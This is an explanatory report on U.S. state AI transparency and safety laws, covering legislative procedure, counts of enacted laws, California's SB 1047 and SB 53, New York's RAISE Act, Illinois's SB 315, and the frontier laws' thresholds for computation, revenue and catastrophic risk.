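# State AI transparency and safety laws in the United States and public support for them

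## What state AI laws are and how states make them

State AI laws are U.S. state statutes that regulate how people and organizations build and use artificial intelligence. A few apply to the companies that train the most powerful models. Many more cover a particular product, such as a chatbot, or use, such as screening job applicants, and many others only set rules for how state agencies may use AI. Lawmakers' interest grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running tally by a firm that tracks bills for clients, lists fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025.

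Congress has passed no comparable general law. Most AI products cross state lines, which would ordinarily make them a federal concern. But according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a federal framework has been hard to write because AI affects so many areas and changes so quickly. States have passed their own laws over the objections of the Trump administration, which wants a single, light national standard.

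### Why states may act when Congress has not

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. States have long used that power to license doctors, regulate insurers and punish fraud, and they can apply it to chatbots without permission from Congress. Congress could also regulate AI through its power over commerce between the states. Until it does, state AI laws are valid as long as they stay within the Constitution's limits, including its protection of free speech. The National Retail Federation has challenged a New York law in court on free speech grounds because it requires sellers to disclose personalized algorithmic prices, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

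Congress can pass laws that override state laws, which is called preemption. This power rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme law of the land". Congress can make preemption narrow or broad, as Hayden (2026) points out in *Patchwork or Consensus*. A narrow clause might replace state rules on one subject and let states keep stronger protections for children, while a broad one might stop states from regulating AI at all. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order does not itself repeal a state statute.

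### How a bill becomes law, and how the law then changes

The procedure varies by state, but the outline is much the same everywhere except Nebraska, whose legislature has only one chamber. This section follows California's procedure in detail because so many AI laws come from there. California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission, and works in two-year sessions. Anyone can propose a law, but only a member can introduce a bill. Each member can introduce up to 35 bills per session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

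The bill goes first to a policy committee, which examines its substance, and then to an appropriations committee, which examines its cost. If both approve it, the whole chamber votes. The second chamber then repeats the process and, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, usually amends the text again. An amended bill returns to the first chamber for a vote on the changes. If the two chambers still disagree, three senators and three assembly members try to agree on a common version.

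The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Legislators have 60 days to override a veto and need two-thirds of each chamber, according to the California State Capitol Museum. California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes overrides as "extremely rare". The veto therefore gives governors a great deal of influence over AI bills well before the bills reach them. After a governor vetoes a broad bill, sponsors tend to return with a smaller one, a pattern that ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found across several states.

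On average, fewer than 15 percent of state bills become law, according to MultiState, and many fail because time runs out. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce them. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which affects any comparison between 2025 and 2026.

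State laws often take effect months after they are signed, and legislators sometimes change them in the meantime. A year-old account of a state AI law may well describe duties that no longer exist. California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1 unless they specify another date, and other states often allow longer. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which covers the most powerful models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. She signed it on the condition that the legislature amend it to match California's law closely, which the legislature did in March 2026. Colorado's legislators passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and cut it back heavily in 2026.

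### Who enforces these laws

Most state AI laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies. Hayden gives New Hampshire's HB 143 as an example. (HB and SB stand for House bill and Senate bill, and people keep using the numbers after a bill becomes law.) Some legislatures give the job to an agency instead. Utah's consumer protection division, for example, can fine licensed professionals and businesses that fail to tell customers or patients about their use of AI.

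A private right of action lets individuals sue for themselves. California included one in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are built to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with the user. Legislators and companies fight hard over such clauses because anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and a company cannot negotiate with all of those people in advance. An attorney general, by contrast, has a limited staff and chooses which cases to bring.

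The statutes also refer often to developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on customers, patients, employees or citizens. One company can be both. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, is a deployer.

### Three families of law

The laws that matter most for AI companies fall into three families, according to what sets off the duty.

**Duties on frontier developers** apply to companies based on the models they train. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe frontier models as "the largest and most powerful general-purpose models". A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Since no statute can list every such model in advance, legislators define them by the amount of computation used in training. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53,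 which requires developers to publish a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws of this type. Connecticut has adopted only one part of these laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

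**Duties on products and content** depend on what reaches the user, regardless of who trained the underlying model. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Washington's HB 2225 requires a companion chatbot to tell users that it is not a person, and to detect and respond to messages that suggest a user may hurt themselves. This category also includes rules on labeling AI-made images and bans on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people.

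**Duties on those who use AI to make decisions about people** apply when the stakes are high, as in decisions about jobs, loans, apartments or medical treatment. Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious law of this kind. Its original version required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions. It also required deployers to write impact assessments of the systems they used.

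The three families overlap. In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced frontier bills that also required a published plan for protecting children, a concern more typical of chatbot law. Much of what states pass as AI law fits none of the three families, which makes state AI laws hard to count.

### How many laws there are

The most useful series comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which has published an annual review of state technology law since 2022. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 159 new AI laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

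The number of states with new AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 at that point in 2025 to 29. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures. That is possible, but the four states whose legislatures do not meet in even-numbered years could account for up to four of the ten-state drop, and ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. The states without new laws also did not stand out by party or by how much federal broadband money they could lose under the executive order.

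The center publishes its full-year count each December, so 109 is best treated as a minimum. California had enacted nothing by July 1 but has since passed several laws on chatbots and on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier law, SB 315, in July. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written on December 1 for a trade association of technology companies, reports AI bills in nearly every state that held a session in 2026.

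Other trackers give quite different totals for the same year. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* uses a very wide definition of an AI bill. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counts only bills likely to affect private companies. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) falls between the two.

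| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babwah Brennen and colleagues | not given | 159 | AI laws of all kinds, from government use to frontier models |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Anything related to AI, including study groups, budget items and self-driving cars |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | roughly 100 | AI-related bills |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 (11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor) | Bills that could affect private developers and deployers |

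A small part of the difference between these counts comes from when they were made. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws on November 21, and the firm later counted 144 and then 145. Gluck and colleagues published their count in October, when governors had not yet acted on nine bills that had passed both chambers.

Most of the difference between the two counts comes from their scope. MultiState sorted its 144 laws by what they require. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandate and did things like set up a task force, and 22 applied only to public bodies, including a California law on police reports written with AI. That leaves 28 laws with specific mandates for private developers or deployers, close to the 20 in the narrow count. Gluck and colleagues had excluded changes to criminal statutes, along with bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public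 education. Excluding changes to criminal statutes would alone remove many of the deepfake laws. A weekly bill tracker on LexBlog (2026) has a similar scope, leaving out deepfakes, insurance and government use.

The number of AI bills in state legislatures is a poor measure of how much state laws diverge, because few bills become laws that specifically regulate developers or deployers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills in March 2026 as proof that states were heading "in fifty different directions". A similar number of bills in 2025 produced 28 laws with specific mandates for private developers or deployers, a little over 2 percent. In a memo for the Institute for Family Studies written to rebut Sacks, Hayden examined 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found only 33, in 12 states, that specifically regulate developers or deployers.

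A small number of laws can still impose a heavy burden. SB 53 alone binds the country's leading AI companies. According to Jones, the industry mainly complains that definitions, obligations and enforcement standards differ from state to state, and laws in a dozen states would be enough to cause that problem.

### Which subjects draw both parties

Democrats sponsored more than 75 percent of the AI bills in the narrow 2025 count, but Republicans had introduced nearly 41 percent of those that governors signed. Before California's governor signed a batch of bills late in the year, the Republican share of enacted bills was closer to 75 percent. One state could change the share this much because few bills were enacted. Gluck and colleagues also found that Republican bills often dealt with protection from liability and government's own use of AI, while Democratic bills tended to focus on transparency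 and consumer protection.

At the end of 2025 the NYU center described "deepening partisanship" in state technology policy and expected the divide to grow. Six months later its director reported a more bipartisan pattern for AI. The clearest case is companion chatbots, on which only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026 legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14, six in states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers and eight where Republicans did. Laws on AI in mental health care, professional licensing and sexual images made without consent show a similar pattern. Iowa and Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut both limited algorithmic pricing.

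Republicans and Democrats are passing similar AI laws, but in separate states. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed, from 32 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in 2026, and the share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11 to 7 percent. Federal pressure may have steered both parties toward chatbot rules, since the executive order exempts child safety, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes chatbot rules as the "safer path" for states. Babwah Brennen thinks the subject would have drawn attention anyway, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

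The parties still differ on chatbot laws, with Republican-backed bills more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. Democrats have long pushed for broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, but that effort has nearly collapsed, and Colorado's retreat is the main example. All three frontier laws come from Democratic-led states, and the frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had not become law by July. But the partisan divide is less sharp than this suggests, since Illinois's frontier bill passed with nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans, according to ABC News.

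State laws show what legislators could pass and governors would sign under pressure from industry and the federal government. Voters may want more than that, or less, or may not have thought about it much, so the overlap between these laws doesn't establish the "growing consensus among the American people" that Hayden sees in it.

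## How the frontier AI bills passed, shrank or stalled

Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills than the frontier AI laws those states have now. The bills would have banned companies from releasing models that were too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's rewritten.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely, a requirement critics called the kill switch. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm",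 which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. If a violation led to deaths or serious damage, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and on companies that sell computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier models by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS found that the bill's kill switch went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the European Union's AI Act.

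OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier models. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator thought the threat of liability would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and many start-ups build on. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a proposed state agency. It then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it.

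Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models based on their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data.

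A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the amount of computation used to train them, so his objection to using size as the test can't have been decisive. How demanding the earlier bill's duties were, and how many companies opposed them, probably mattered more.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. CSIS describes its main theme as transparency, but the experts also recommended third-party evaluations, in which independent experts test a model's abilities and safeguards. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and in July he expanded it in line with the report.

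SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, written safety plan, incident reports to the state, whistleblower protections and enforcement by the attorney general. It dropped the kill switch requirement, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the duties on sellers of computing power and the fines tied to training costs. Wiener also added a revenue test, so that the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

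According to CSIS, the July version of SB 53 required developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but legislators removed that requirement before they sent the bill to Newsom. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. That is plausible, though legislators also had to satisfy Newsom, who had vetoed the previous attempt.

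Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. Anthropic had published its own proposal that summer, and CSIS notes that the company meant it as a template for legislators. The proposal applied only to the largest developers and centered on disclosure, as SB 53 does. It was weaker than the law in that it did not require developers to secure a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

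OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal testing or to the European Union's code of practice. When Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he objected that it regulates how companies develop the technology rather than how people use it, and he thought this would favor the biggest companies.

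### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry, sponsored the New York bill. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it measured a company's size by its spending on training.

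New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on December 19, 2025, and the next month legislators introduced the amendment to align it with California's SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning that other states copy California.

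| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on training computation | Those with revenue above $500 million that develop frontier models |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Public documents | A safety and security protocol, with redactions | A safety framework and transparency reports, as in SB 53 |
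| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was dropped. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's guide to the act that Hochul signed in December, says the act requires a yearly independent audit and leaves open whether the amendment will keep it. CSIS found the requirement only in the initial version of the bill and reports that it was dropped before the signing because of "fierce opposition." Kilpatrick cites the bill as A6453-A, but the legislature passed a later version, A6453-B, so the firm was probably describing an outdated text. If so, industry had defeated the audit requirement before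 Hochul began to negotiate.

New York gave up its power to punish a reckless release and cut the maximum fine by 90%. In exchange, it got a regulator that California lacks. According to Kilpatrick, the new office will assess large developers on an ongoing basis, publish yearly reports and charge the companies fees to fund its work. It can also issue rules, so it could add detail to the developers' duties, and perhaps add new duties, without new legislation. New York also kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's usual 15 days, but it did not adopt California's whistleblower protections.

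The amendment also came after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which he signed eight days before Hochul signed the act. A New York law that closely matched California's would add little to what companies already had to do, so it would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws. No one has shown that the order influenced Hochul, but it gave both sides a reason to settle on California's text.

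### How Illinois added an audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 at the end of May 2026, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Early in the year, safety advocates had generally been expected to avoid big fights for a year and watch how California's law worked, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

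Most of SB 315 follows the California and New York laws closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies three additions: stronger internal channels for employees to report concerns, a clause that stops Illinois cities from regulating AI, and a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a year after most of the law.

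Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, calling the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards to audit against. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the delay to 2028 leaves enough time and that the law will create demand for auditors. The trade groups were right about the state of the profession in 2026. Whether the paper is right depends on whether demand from a handful of very large customers can build a profession in about eighteen months.

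Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, which left the trade groups without the support of the companies the law would affect most. OpenAI's endorsement was surprising because in April 2026 it was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for it. According to PPC Land, SB 3444 would have shielded AI companies from liability for mass casualties. It also required a public safety plan. Even while supporting a state bill, Niedermeyer argued for federal regulation to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

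According to Fortune (2026), a rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. About six weeks later, OpenAI was supporting SB 315.

The lack of progress in Congress is part of the explanation. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the state campaign as Lehane's backup plan after the industry's push for a friendly federal law failed. He wanted a "critical mass" of states to pass safety laws that the industry could accept, and called the plan "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had often been at odds with OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company had accepted mandatory audits.

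A week after Pritzker signed, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard in practice. These laws would have three core elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that anything more risked "policy creep", a patchwork of laws that would take engineers' time away from safety, especially at small companies. He also said states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

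Lehane counted audits as part of the common approach although only Illinois required them, so OpenAI had raised its own minimum. But he listed whistleblower protections only for a federal law, not among the core elements for states. The plan also suits a company that already has to comply in California. Second and third laws with nearly the same text add little to its compliance costs and make it harder for the next state to try something different.

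After Illinois, OpenAI also endorsed four California bills in September 2026, while they were awaiting Newsom's decision, according to Forkast. One dealt with independent risk assessments and another with standards for AI auditors.

The two endorsements only partly explain the unanimous House vote. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws on its own, and CSIS reports that concern about frontier safety then rose even in the Trump administration. Illinois legislators voted the following month. The endorsements, the news about Mythos and the availability of two tested texts to copy all favored passage, but the vote count doesn't show how much each one mattered.

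### The bills that stalled or shrank

Massachusetts has come closest to passing a fourth frontier law, and its version would be the strictest. A stand-alone bill by Senator Barry Finegold left its first committee in October 2025 and went to the Senate's budget committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). CSIS found that the bill, like SB 53, made outside evaluation optional.

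In July 2026, Massachusetts senators put frontier rules into a $575.4 million economic development package and made them much stricter on the floor. Senator Rush's amendment, printed as Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly audit, a new public risk report at least every 180 days and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models, assess the danger themselves and state publicly whether they disagreed with the company's account. Illinois auditors, by contrast, will check whether a company has complied with the law. The Massachusetts attorney general would write standards for evaluators and could publish ratings of them.

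The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) dates the vote to July 23, though the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that it came just after midnight. Finegold said the state could keep its residents safe and still be "a globally competitive powerhouse". The House had passed its own version of the package 148 to 2. On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's text, and the two chambers appointed six negotiators, including Finegold, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026).

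In earlier years, the package would have needed unanimous support to pass after July 31. New rules let legislators keep working on bills under negotiation, according to Associated Industries of Massachusetts (2026), an employers' group. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that 13 bills were still unfinished by November 17 and that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect legislators to complete them all. Legislators were no more certain of finishing on December 3, according to *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest* (Lisinski, 2026). Any bill that has not reached the governor by January 5, 2027 will expire. The economic package appears to be among the unfinished bills, and even if it passes, the negotiators could leave out the AI rules.

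Republicans have also introduced frontier AI bills. Michigan's HB 4668, which Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, would make third-party audits mandatory, but in June 2026 CSIS judged it "not close to final approval". In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored the state's frontier bill, HB 286. The White House told legislators that it opposed the bill, and the legislature ended its session in March without passing it. No Republican-led state has enacted a frontier law. This may be partly because Republicans have more to lose by defying the president than Democrats such as Hochul and Pritzker did.

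New York left whistleblower protections out of its law, and Connecticut later adopted them on their own. New Jersey sometimes appears on lists of states with a frontier law, probably by mistake. The caption to MultiState's May 2026 map lists it with California and New York, but the accompanying article and Davis Wright Tremaine both call Illinois the third state to act.

### A workable minimum, or laws that industry bargained down

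CSIS treats state legislation as an experiment that Congress can learn from. The strictest bills failed, and bills that mirrored what companies already did became law. Twenty leading AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, before any state required it. On this view, California, New York and Illinois have found a minimum standard that governments can enforce and companies can meet.

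California's SB 1047 would have required a kill switch, and New York's bill would have banned dangerous releases, but neither provision took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. They failed because companies and investors objected and the two governors agreed with enough of the objections. That is evidence of bargaining power, but it doesn't show whether the provisions were workable. Both legislatures had already passed the stronger text, so the governors mattered at least as much as the lobbyists.

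The idea that industry bargaining weakened the laws fits 2024 and 2025 well but 2026 less well. Once the companies had a text they could accept, they had every reason to keep it unchanged. But two months after New York aligned its law with that text, Illinois added the audits that lobbying had helped remove elsewhere, despite opposition from three trade groups. The Massachusetts Senate voted for independent testing of models about a week after Lehane warned states against policy creep. OpenAI did endorse the Illinois audit, but advocates had been asking for one since SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed entirely.

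The additions, though, only check what companies disclose or produce more disclosure. None of the three enacted laws forbids a company to release a model because it is too dangerous, or requires it to be able to shut a model down. Industry seems to have prevailed, at least for now, on what kind of law states pass, and states have since asked for more within those limits. A Massachusetts law that kept the testing duty would go further, since a company would find it awkward to release a model that its own evaluator had publicly called unsafe.

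## Which developers, models and harms the frontier laws cover

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to companies based on how much computation they used to train a model, and the heavier duties also depend on revenue. A definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a company must assess. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three states' thresholds as "materially identical".

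| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developer's own later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Revenue of a large frontier developer | Above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Scale of catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
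| Required link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated |
| Academic exemption | None | New York colleges and universities doing AI research | None |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a public list | Every year, with a public list |
| Safety framework due | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

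### How much computation counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A program built only to predict the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside the law, however much computation was used to train it.

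Outsiders usually estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

- A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of the threshold.
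- A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just above it.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. If the second model used 50 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, the formula would give 6 × 10^24, far below the threshold. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether the laws apply.

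The formula covers the main training run, but all three laws also count "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model. The law would apply before training finished, since a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" such a model.

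The laws are less clear about what happens when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of freely downloadable, or open-weight, models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the computation used to train Qwen originally counts toward Airbnb's total, a small adjustment for customer service might make Airbnb a frontier developer. Airbnb would also struggle to check, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used.

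The wording of the California and New York laws gives Airbnb a fairly good defense. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold, and Airbnb itself would have used very little. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks those words, so whether it covers Airbnb is a more open question. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not reach companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but that list doesn't mention fine-tuning.

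### What the revenue test changes

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer. The total includes revenue from affiliates, which are companies under common control, so Google DeepMind is counted together with the rest of Alphabet. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells little would stay below the threshold. California legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

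Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid all frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois charge these large developers fees to pay for oversight, and Illinois will require them to hire auditors.

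In all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law, but none of the three acts sets a fine for that.

### Which companies are covered in 2026

California doesn't publish a list of covered companies. New York and Illinois will publish lists once their laws take effect in 2027, but only of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company that wrongly believed it was exempt would be missing from the lists.

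The best available list for 2026 therefore comes from several unofficial sources. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with "a handful of others". Anthropic has confirmed that it is covered by publishing a compliance framework for SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI is very likely covered too, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the company's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the research group's data to pass 10^26 operations.

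The evidence is weaker for companies other than these five. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies that had published safety policies of the kind SB 53 requires, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. All three easily pass the revenue test, but companies can publish policies voluntarily, so having one doesn't show that a company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

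The number of covered models should grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. These models would come from a smaller number of companies, since the leading developers each release several.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

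- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet the tests of both scale and cause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* incorrectly lists the casualty threshold and the causes as if any one were enough. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

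This leaves out most of the harms people commonly associate with AI, including biased hiring decisions, sexual deepfakes, invasions of privacy and lost jobs. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, those deaths would not be covered either, because they would not be a single incident and encouraging suicide is not among the listed causes.

The cyberattack clause has a less obvious gap. It would not seem to cover an attack in which criminals directed a model step by step, even if the attack did $2 billion of damage, because people were supervising the model. It would cover the same attack if they launched the model and left it to run alone. A developer that followed the definition closely could leave supervised attacks out of its safety framework, even though they may be more likely.

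Governor Hochul's rewrite made New York's law broader in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that legislators passed in 2025 covered harm only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it, the harm was a "probable consequence" of that conduct, and the developer could not have "reasonably prevented" it by other means. The rewrite adopted California's definition, which has none of these conditions. But the earlier definition supported a ban on dangerous releases, while the new one mainly determines what companies have to assess and disclose.

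### Is computation the right test?

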